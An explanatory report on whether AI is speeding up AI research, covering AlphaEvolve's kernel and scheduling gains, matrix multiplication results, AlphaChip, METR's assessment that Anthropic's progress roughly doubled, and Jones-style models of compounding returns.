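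Some successors try to measure more directly an agent's ability to improve. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the success of all its descendants. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues went further by making the improver editable. Their "hyperagent" is a single program in which one part solves tasks and another rewrites the whole program, including itself.

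They also ran the clearest version of the decisive test. They let hyperagents evolve on two jobs, predicting whether conferences would accept papers and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then froze the improver and gave it 50 attempts to build an agent for a new job, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. The original improver's median gain over five runs was zero. Improvers from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which had evolved on the same two jobs with hand-tailored instructions, also gained almost nothing. The evolved hyperagents made large gains. A further test showed that nearly all the benefit came from the improver, not from the task-solving part that came with it.

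This is good evidence that a system can learn to improve other agents and use that skill in a new field. The evolved hyperagents had added a lasting memory and a record of which changes worked, which are useful for almost any job. But the first grading agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the later gain came from fixing the format. The test also equalized the number of attempts but not the computation spent on each. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

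Srikanth and colleagues ran a harder comparison, which they call the ignition test. They used AIDE-47 to run the outer loop and compared it with AIDE-human, the agent that had produced it. Each had three runs of 50 steps to improve a copy of AIDE-47. The average final grades were 0.780 for AIDE-47 and 0.782 for AIDE-human. AIDE-47 reached its final level after about 20 steps and AIDE-human after about 40, but the runs varied too much for this difference to be conclusive.

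The result doesn't rule out compounding. AIDE-human was a strong opponent with two years of engineering behind it, and the test didn't include the original AIDE agent, which AIDE-47 might have beaten easily. Srikanth and colleagues say a firm answer would take more runs, each followed by tests on outside benchmarks, and that this would be prohibitively expensive.

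## Do AI-designed algorithms and chips speed up AI itself?

AI systems already help companies train new models faster, but the gains published so far are small. In the best-documented case, a system built on Google's Gemini models found a change that cut Gemini's own training time by about 1 per cent. A change like this makes the next model cheaper to train, unlike rewriting a scaffold, which leaves the model unchanged.

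### How AlphaEvolve searches for better programs

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the Google DeepMind system that found this change. A user gives AlphaEvolve a working program, marks the parts it may rewrite, and supplies an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and scores it. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
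2. It shows these programs and their scores to a Gemini model, which writes a change to the first one.
3. The evaluator scores the new program, starting with quick tests so that bad programs cost little.
4. The new program goes into the database with its scores.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the model supplying variation and the evaluator measuring fitness. The evaluator, which is the loop's verifier, runs the code, so a mistaken suggestion from the model usually just gets a low score.

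FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, rewrote single functions of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from its model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples, so it can spend around 100 hours of computing on testing one candidate. AlphaEvolve worked less well when Novikov and colleagues made it start from the original program every time, or gave it only a small model. A better Gemini should therefore improve AlphaEvolve.

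AlphaEvolve runs only the search half of a search-and-distil loop. It keeps the good programs but doesn't change Gemini's weights. Novikov and colleagues call distilling the results into the next Gemini "a natural next step", but Google seems not to have published any account of doing so. Google DeepMind's May update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), lists many new uses but doesn't mention such training. Novikov and colleagues also cite a smaller project that kept training its model during the search, and say the benefit at AlphaEvolve's scale needs more investigation.

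### What Google has gained

One of AlphaEvolve's first uses was in scheduling. Google's data centres assign each job to a machine with enough free processors and memory. A machine that runs out of one can't take more jobs, so whatever it has left of the other goes to waste. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the available machines:

score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. The last two terms favour machines where these shares are equal. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free scores −3. A machine with 5 processors and 64 gigabytes free scores −4.6, because the job would leave it with 48 gigabytes of memory but only one processor.

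Google tested the formula on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, then introduced it in all its data centres. It recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity on average. Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), adds that the formula had been in use for over a year. But the 0.7 per cent is a share of all Google's computing, which also runs services such as Search and YouTube, so we can't tell from it how much of the recovered capacity went to AI.

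The gain in training came from speeding up a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on an AI chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices (grids of numbers) by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and the chip's memory. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the tiles. Novikov and colleagues used half of a collection of real matrix shapes to develop the rule and the other half to test it. The kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average with this rule than with the one written by Google's experts, and this speedup reduced Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

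These two figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5 per cent of training time. Running 1.23 times as fast cuts the kernel's time by 19 per cent, and 19 per cent of 5 per cent is about 1 per cent. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5 per cent of training time.

AlphaEvolve also cut the time engineers spent optimizing the kernel from several months to days, according to Novikov and colleagues, though the original figure in the announcement was "weeks" rather than months. In a separate test, AlphaEvolve sped up a widely used kernel for attention, the core operation of transformer networks, by 32 per cent. That version of the kernel was for running a trained model on graphics chips, so the speedup did not apply to training.

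Later reports describe wider use but don't update the main figures. Google Cloud, which sells access to AlphaEvolve, repeats the same 0.7, 23 and 1 per cent. According to the May 2026 update, AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing a chip's cache, or fast temporary memory, a job that had taken people months. It also helped cut the storage space that software needs by nearly 9 per cent, through changes to compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions. Slides from the compiler project LLVM (2025) show the same loop, in which AlphaEvolve proposes a rule in C++ and the compiler's own tools score it.

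The update's largest training gains came from outside Google. Schrödinger, a company that simulates molecules, made its models of the forces between atoms roughly four times as fast to train and run. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models and improved the model's quality. Google's engineers had already spent years tuning Gemini's code, which probably explains much of the gap between these gains and Gemini's 1 per cent.

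Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. *KernelEvolve* applies the idea to kernels for several kinds of AI chip and scores each variant by its speedup over a standard compiled version. So the method doesn't depend on Google's models, although it still needs a good evaluator.

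### How much a 1 per cent saving feeds back

A company that trains its model in 1 per cent less time can spend the saving on training it for longer. This has about the same effect as having 1 per cent more computing power. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks to compare the general ability of models, gives a rough idea of what that is worth. In estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, a model gains about 6.5 ECI points for each unit of the natural logarithm of its training computation:

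gain = 6.5 × ln(1 / 0.99) ≈ 0.065 points

For comparison, one of the estimates they cite is that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so reaching a given level of ability takes a third as much training computation as it did a year earlier. On the same scale, that equals about 7.1 points a year.

| Improvement | Equivalent computing power | ECI points gained | Number needed to match a year of tripling |
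|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent less training time | 1.01 times | 0.065 | 109 |
| 10 per cent less training time | 1.11 times | 0.68 | 10 |
| Training twice as efficient | 2 times | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Training three times as efficient | 3 times | 7.1 | 1 |

About 11 savings of 1 per cent in a year would speed up algorithmic progress by a tenth. Doubling its pace would take 109, or roughly two a week. Google has published one such saving for Gemini, but it may have found others, since companies have little reason to publish every improvement to their training code. Some estimates put algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year, and matching that pace would take about 229 savings a year.

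The saving feeds back only if the slightly better model then speeds up research. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each ECI point has recently raised the productivity of AI research by about 9 per cent. At that rate, 0.065 points would raise it by 0.6 per cent, which would be very hard to detect. Novikov and colleagues themselves call the gains moderate and say the feedback takes months.

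The time AlphaEvolve saves engineers could matter more than any one of its discoveries. If a team can optimize a kernel in three days instead of three months, it can try about 30 times as many optimizations in a year. Anthropic tests a related skill by asking its models to speed up training code. But there are only so many 1 per cent savings to find, and engineers will tend to look for the largest savings first.

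### Matrix multiplication from AlphaTensor to 9/4

Most of the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying matrices, so matrix multiplication looks like an ideal target for self-improvement. The ordinary method for two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, so the same method can be used again to multiply the blocks. Doubling n then multiplies the number of multiplications by 7 instead of 8, so it grows as about n^2.81.

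Researchers have since tried to improve on this in two ways. One is to find exact recipes for multiplying small matrices. DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) searched for these using AlphaZero's method, treating the search as a one-player game in which each move adds a multiplication and the aim is to finish in as few moves as possible. For 4-by-4 matrices, Strassen's method takes 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a recipe with 47, but it works only in binary arithmetic, where every number is 0 or 1.

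AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of real or complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. This was the first improvement in that setting for 56 years. AlphaEvolve found it by making 15 successive changes to a program that searches for such methods. Overall, it beat the best known methods for 14 sizes of matrix, though not for 3-by-3 or 5-by-5.

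The other way is to lower the exponent, which describes how the work grows as matrices become very large. Applying AlphaEvolve's 48-step method repeatedly gives an exponent of 2.79, well above the theoretical record. *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry on a site that tracks open problems, listed that record as 2.371339 in August 2026. Most researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2, and nobody had proved that it must be higher.

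*OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI broke the record within months, publishing a method in early October with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, found by an internal model. The computer scientist Rafael Pass then published an independent proof. Later that month, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained the result and gave an explicit algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the 111-page paper of 24 November in which OpenAI presented a proof, partly checked by computer, that 9/4 is the lowest possible exponent.

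### Why a better exponent may not make chips faster

An exponent leaves out the constant that multiplies the number of steps. Suppose the new method takes C × n^2.25 steps and the ordinary method takes n³. The new method takes fewer steps only when n is greater than C^(4/3), which is about 464 if C is 100 and 100 million if C is a million. At two bytes per entry, a single matrix with 100 million rows and columns would fill 20,000 terabytes. The matrices in today's language models typically have thousands or tens of thousands of rows. Earlier methods with exponents near 2.37 have such large constants that nobody uses them in practice, and there seems to be no published test of the 9/4 method on a real chip.

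Counting multiplications also leaves out additions, memory traffic and rounding errors. One round of Strassen's method uses seven block multiplications instead of eight, but 18 block additions instead of four. AI chips have special circuits that do ordinary matrix multiplication fast, while the extra additions mostly involve moving numbers to and from memory. Methods like Strassen's can also increase rounding errors, which matters because AI chips often use low-precision numbers to save time.

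These methods can still help at practical sizes. DeepMind also had AlphaTensor search for methods that ran fast on particular chips, instead of those with the fewest multiplications. In 2022, DeepMind reported that the methods it found multiplied large matrices 10 to 20 per cent faster than commonly used ones on a graphics chip and a TPU, both from 2017. AlphaEvolve's 23 per cent gain came from choosing better tiles, without changing the underlying mathematics. So far, the published savings in Gemini's training come from this kind of engineering rather than from a lower exponent.

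### Chip design and the AlphaChip dispute

AI can also help design the chips that future models will run on. AlphaEvolve's first contribution was to remove some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU. Google's designers confirmed the change was correct, but Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that standard design software independently found the same improvement at a later stage, so the finished chip might have been the same without AlphaEvolve. In the 2026 update, Google DeepMind describes AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next TPUs, but doesn't say how much faster or more efficient it has made them.

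An older Google system, AlphaChip, decides where to put a chip's components. It places the large ones, mostly blocks of memory, one at a time on a grid, much as a Go program places stones. A conventional method then arranges the much smaller logic cells, and the system scores the layout by its estimated wire length and crowding. Reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose placements that score well. The network trains on earlier designs, which should help it with new ones. In *Nature* in 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported that the system produced layouts in less than six hours that matched or beat those of human experts.

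Other chip-design researchers doubted this, partly because Google hadn't released enough code and data to check it. A team led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt much of the method and reported in 2023 that it generally did worse than commercial software and simulated annealing, a much older technique that makes random changes and keeps mainly those that help. Google's researchers replied that the team hadn't first trained the system on earlier designs, had used far less computing power and had stopped training too soon. They also noted that Google had used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of TPU.

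Google's objection about practice is strong, because AlphaChip's main advantage was supposed to be that it learned from earlier designs. But Google's use of the layouts in real chips doesn't show that they were better than the layouts other tools could have produced with the same time and computing power. Outsiders can't easily make that comparison because the TPU designs are confidential.

According to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese review of self-improving AI, OpenAI has also reported that AI improved chip design by up to about 14 per cent in power, performance and area, the three standard measures. "Up to" suggests this was the best case, and the combined figure doesn't show how much of the gain was in speed. If a whole chip did 14 per cent more training computation for the same cost, the gain would be worth about 0.85 ECI points, or 13 savings of 1 per cent.

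### Why the chip loop is slow

Google can start using a better kernel within days on chips it already owns, but a better chip design takes much longer to put into use. Novikov and colleagues say that designing a chip often takes years, including months that engineers spend rewriting its circuits by hand. A factory then needs months to make the chips, and Google has to test them and install them in data centres before it can use them to train a model that might help design the next chip.

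Faster design helps little once the other stages take up most of the time. Suppose a chip takes two years to design and another year to manufacture and install. If AI cut the design time to one month, the whole cycle would shrink from 36 months to 13. Cutting the design time further, to a day, would save less than another month.

At that original pace, a 14 per cent improvement per three-year cycle is about 4.5 per cent a year. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, it will rise 27-fold over the same three years. A new chip also helps only the data centres that install it, while better software can often run on existing chips.

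### Savings with and without a near ceiling

Some improvements can't continue for long. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a kernel running at 50 per cent of maximum efficiency can only double. Even if all of Gemini's training ran at 50 per cent and AI raised it to 100, the one-time gain would equal less than eight months of algorithmic progress at a tripling per year. Similarly, better scheduling can recover only the capacity that is being wasted. For matrix multiplication, OpenAI's November proof puts the lowest possible exponent at 9/4, although practical methods are still far from that limit.

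Better training methods have no such obvious limit. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to train a model to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a standard measure of text prediction fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is far more than faster kernels alone could provide. Researchers can change what a network learns from, how it learns and how its parts fit together, and nobody knows how much further these changes could reduce the computation needed.

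But these larger improvements are also harder for AI to test. Running a kernel on a chip quickly shows whether it gives the right output faster, while judging a new network design can take a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most where testing takes little time or compute, which could produce spurts of progress that end when those parts of the process have little room left to improve.

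AlphaEvolve has also begun to work on the harder kind of problem. Google DeepMind's 2026 update says that it is "rapidly advancing neural network building blocks", but gives no figures for the effect on Gemini. A building block that made training even 10 per cent more efficient in a full-sized model would make a bigger difference than nine kernel improvements like the one Google reported in 2025.

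## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

By October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between early 2024 and late 2025, and AI's help with the research was probably the main reason. METR made this estimate after studying the company's internal data for eleven weeks. The estimate is uncertain and covers only one company, and most of the evidence behind it isn't public.

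Much larger figures also circulate, such as eight times as much code and twelve times as much output, but they measure different things. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and AI cuts those 20 hours to four. Coding is now five times as fast, but the other 20 hours of work remain, so the old week's work takes 24 hours. The researcher therefore gets 1.67 times as much done overall, and this figure is their uplift.

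Code volume may meanwhile rise tenfold, because code now takes so little effort that the researcher writes programs nobody would have bothered to write before. The pace of progress, or how quickly the company's models get better, may rise by less than 1.67 times, because new ideas also need computing power for experiments and faster coding doesn't supply more chips.

### METR's trial with software developers

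In early 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly assigned the tasks on which open-source developers could use AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower, as METR researcher Kwa (2026) recalls in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*.

That result is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because the developers used models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kwa also attributes part of the effect to their inexperience with AI. METR later could no longer run such a trial because developers were too reluctant to work without AI. The people least willing to give up AI are probably those it helps most, so a trial with only the remaining volunteers would tend to understate the benefit. In a METR survey, engineers and researchers estimated their own uplift at around 2x.

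The trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) was similarly cautious about this survey when it reviewed the report in May. It thought the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were badly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence.

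### Anthropic's evidence of June 2026

Anthropic reported in June, from internal data, that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

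Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. However, code that works isn't always good enough to keep. According to a March 2026 research update in METR's *Notes*, open-source maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench. Newer models may do better.

In March, Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

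In one scored test, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The test's starting code clearly left a lot of room for improvement, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast. Google's engineers, by contrast, had already tuned Gemini's training code for years before AlphaEvolve saved another 1 per cent.

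The other test was the open research problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The lowest expected score is the weak model's own, and the highest is the strong model's after training on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, closing half the gap would mean reaching 70. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

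The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized production models. That is a serious limitation, because an improvement that works only in the test setting doesn't help build the next model. The comparison also gave the agents far more working hours than two people have in a week.

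### From code volume to researcher uplift

Kwa tried to work out how much more research eight times as much code represents. In the simplest version, a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking and discussion, and AI speeds up only the code:

U = M^β

Here U is the uplift, M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, U is √8, or about 2.8.

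The uplift hardly changes if coding and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, researchers will spend the time AI saves them on the work that is now the bottleneck. In Kwa's example, they code for only 17 per cent of their time, so AI must have made coding 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code, and the uplift is 2.75. If the two are easy to substitute, researchers might code for 83 per cent of their time, but at only 4.8 times the old speed, and the uplift is 2.91. Kwa notes that this stability is a mathematical coincidence that occurs when M is close to e², or 7.4.

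A bigger problem is that a line of code may be worth less than before. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long for the same task, which is Kwa's rough central figure, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold, and a more detailed version of the calculation gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Some of the extra code is also barely useful; one of Kwa's examples from METR is a tool for drawing the links between a project's tasks. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though other METR staff disagree with the assumptions.

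In April 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gave a much lower figure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Its best guess was an uplift of about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. It also thought that Anthropic employees who had studied the question would put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

To convert uplift into the pace of research, Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace is roughly uplift^0.55 × compute^0.45. If experimental compute stays the same, the estimates convert as follows.

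| Researcher uplift | Where the figure comes from | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Redwood Research's guess | 1.27 times |
| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate | 1.66 times |
| 2.83 | Kwa's simplest calculation | 1.77 times |
| 3.5 | The uplift needed for a doubling | 2 times |
| 4 | Median answer from Anthropic's staff | 2.14 times |

In April, Anthropic said in the documentation for Mythos Preview that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress. If the formula is about right, that is inconsistent with a true uplift of four, which is another reason to think the staff's estimates were too high.

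### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's next study avoided most of these conversions by measuring how quickly the models improved. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data included scores for models Anthropic hadn't released, though METR didn't try those models itself.

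The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall estimate was about twice the earlier pace, though it said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

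Including the newer, unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the public models, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. A single jump would be little help in predicting future progress. The internal models make that argument harder to defend.

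When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the first explanation is right, the 1.9-fold figure is too high, because understated early scores make later growth look faster. The choice of index may also matter. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more coding and long multi-step tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on advanced mathematics.

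METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed to the initial speedup in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's share and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7.

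This share is the weakest part of the assessment, because progress can speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of 90 per cent to April 2024, roughly when companies began to build reasoning models and rely more on reinforcement learning. That acceleration was nearly as large as the new one, even though AI agents could do very little research at the time. A new training method could have had a similar effect at Anthropic in 2025.

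METR may have had a good answer to this question, but readers can't check it. METR writes in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have answered the question.

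Anthropic provided free use of its models but didn't pay for the study. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked that person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

The 1.9 figure also applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR doesn't know how far it applies to work with vaguer goals. Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which makes recent growth harder to measure.

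### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs.

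In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found a speedup of more than twofold plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

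METR's evaluators agree in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they think those models may already have crossed the threshold, and they say the public report understated the acceleration. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who also works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from its results that Anthropic had already met it.

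The public evidence can't settle this. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is compatible with either answer, and 1.97 and 2 differ by far less than the error in any of these measurements. The answer also depends on how strictly one reads the second condition. If AI's own contribution has to double the pace, and AI causes 80 per cent of the acceleration, total progress would have to reach 2.25 times its old rate.

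Cotra also points out that a doubled pace of progress implies a much larger uplift for researchers. Suppose better methods used to supply half of each year's progress, and extra training compute the other half. To double the total without adding compute any faster, methods must improve three times as fast. If methods had supplied two-thirds of progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast.

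Finding better methods takes both labour and experimental compute. If the two matter about equally, the uplift has to be roughly the square of the increase. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra takes the increase to be two- to threefold, which gives an uplift of 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. An uplift of 10 would be as if every researcher had ten days for each day that passed outside. This is different from having ten times as many staff, who would have to divide up the work and coordinate.

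Anthropic's staff gave similar figures in informal polls, with estimates of up to 12 times in October. METR gave these little weight because people had answered without much thought, and the 2025 trial is another reason for caution. In Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of only 3.5 is enough to double the pace of research, mainly because the formula leaves out the part of progress that comes from training compute. So even if research is going twice as fast, the uplift could plausibly be from about 3 to 10.

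### Evidence beyond Anthropic

OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It has reported a 100-fold rise in the share of its research compute used for coding agents. Since a share can't exceed 100 per cent, that share must have started at 1 per cent or less. The rise shows that OpenAI relies on agents much more than it did, but compute is an input to research, and a company could use 100 times as much of it for agents and get only twice as much research done.

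Another approach is to count discoveries. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models had raised the rate. Longer programs and optimistic staff can't inflate such a count. But a rise might come from more people searching, or from companies running thousands of agents on famous problems, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes. The August data don't include the most striking cases, because the Navier–Stokes proof appeared in September, the new method for matrix multiplication in October and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

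Those cases show that AI can speed up mathematics dramatically, but a proof is far easier to check than a new way of training a large model. Public contests in AI research itself are therefore useful, even if they are small. In one of these, the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR has also sorted the contributions to the speedrun into those made by people and those made by agents.

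### Can AI choose the experiments?

As AI takes over the coding, research depends more on judging which problems and experiments are worth the effort, which researchers call taste. Anthropic tested one part of this using 129 real sessions in which its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It gave different Claude models the work up to that point and had them suggest what to do next. Another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

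Anthropic picked moments when the human choice was known to be poor, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, although with 129 cases each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points. A judge from the same family of models may also favour suggestions like its own.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a much stronger test, in which the experiments are actually run. It consists of eight new research tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model under test proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it on a single graphics chip, and the model uses the results to decide what to try next. The experiments can use 40 hours of chip time in all. The coding agent is always the same, so a model can't score higher by writing better code.

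Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits but had no AI help with designing experiments. The study compared the model with the best expert on each task. If that expert used 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If this carried over to real research, it would matter a lot, because choosing experiments twice as well has about the same effect as running them on hardware twice as fast.

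The models' final scores have risen less dramatically, doubling relative to the experts' scores every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. So the newest models reach an expert's result much sooner, but the quality of their final results is still rising at the old rate. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems themselves and designed the tasks to give quick, clear feedback. A model gets far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes when each experiment is a large training run.

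*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests the earlier stage, when researchers decide what to work on. It compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the papers that human researchers in the same fields later wrote. The agents often picked the same problems, and for similar reasons, but were much less likely to propose the same concrete approaches. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap. Newer models didn't help either. Models trained before 2026 matched more of the human ideas than later ones that might have seen the papers.

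This measure is flawed because it counts a good idea as a failure if no human pursued it. Even so, the result is some evidence against the common view that people are needed mainly to choose problems. In *IdeaTaste*, the agents could find problems but had trouble turning them into research plans like the ones people chose. TasteVal's models planned experiments well, but they were given a fixed goal and a score after every attempt. The two results are compatible if AI judgement is strong where feedback comes quickly and weaker where a researcher must commit to an approach before seeing any results.

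At Anthropic, people still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. They also review code, and Anthropic expects this to slow its work if Claude writes code faster than people can read it. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. But Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

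## When would the gains compound?

Each improvement in AI gives researchers a better tool for finding the next one, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. AI progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips only if the extra help outweighs the extra difficulty. The best public calculation, from September 2026, suggests that the help was a little over half the amount needed, but the calculation's main inputs are poorly measured.

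### Ideas that get harder to find

The economist Charles Jones published the usual model of this trade-off in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

Ȧ = R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the speed at which it rises, and R is research effort. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as fast, because some of them pursue the same ideas. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the rate of growth:

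growth = R^λ / A^β

If β is 0.5 and research effort stays constant, growth slows by 29 per cent each time efficiency doubles. If the first doubling took a year, the tenth would take almost 23 years. Cunningham and colleagues point out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors follow this pattern and have needed ever more research to keep growing steadily.

Suppose AI does all the research, using a fixed number of chips. Doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Growth is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it speeds up if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β, called the return to research, is the number of times efficiency can double per doubling of research effort without growth slowing down.

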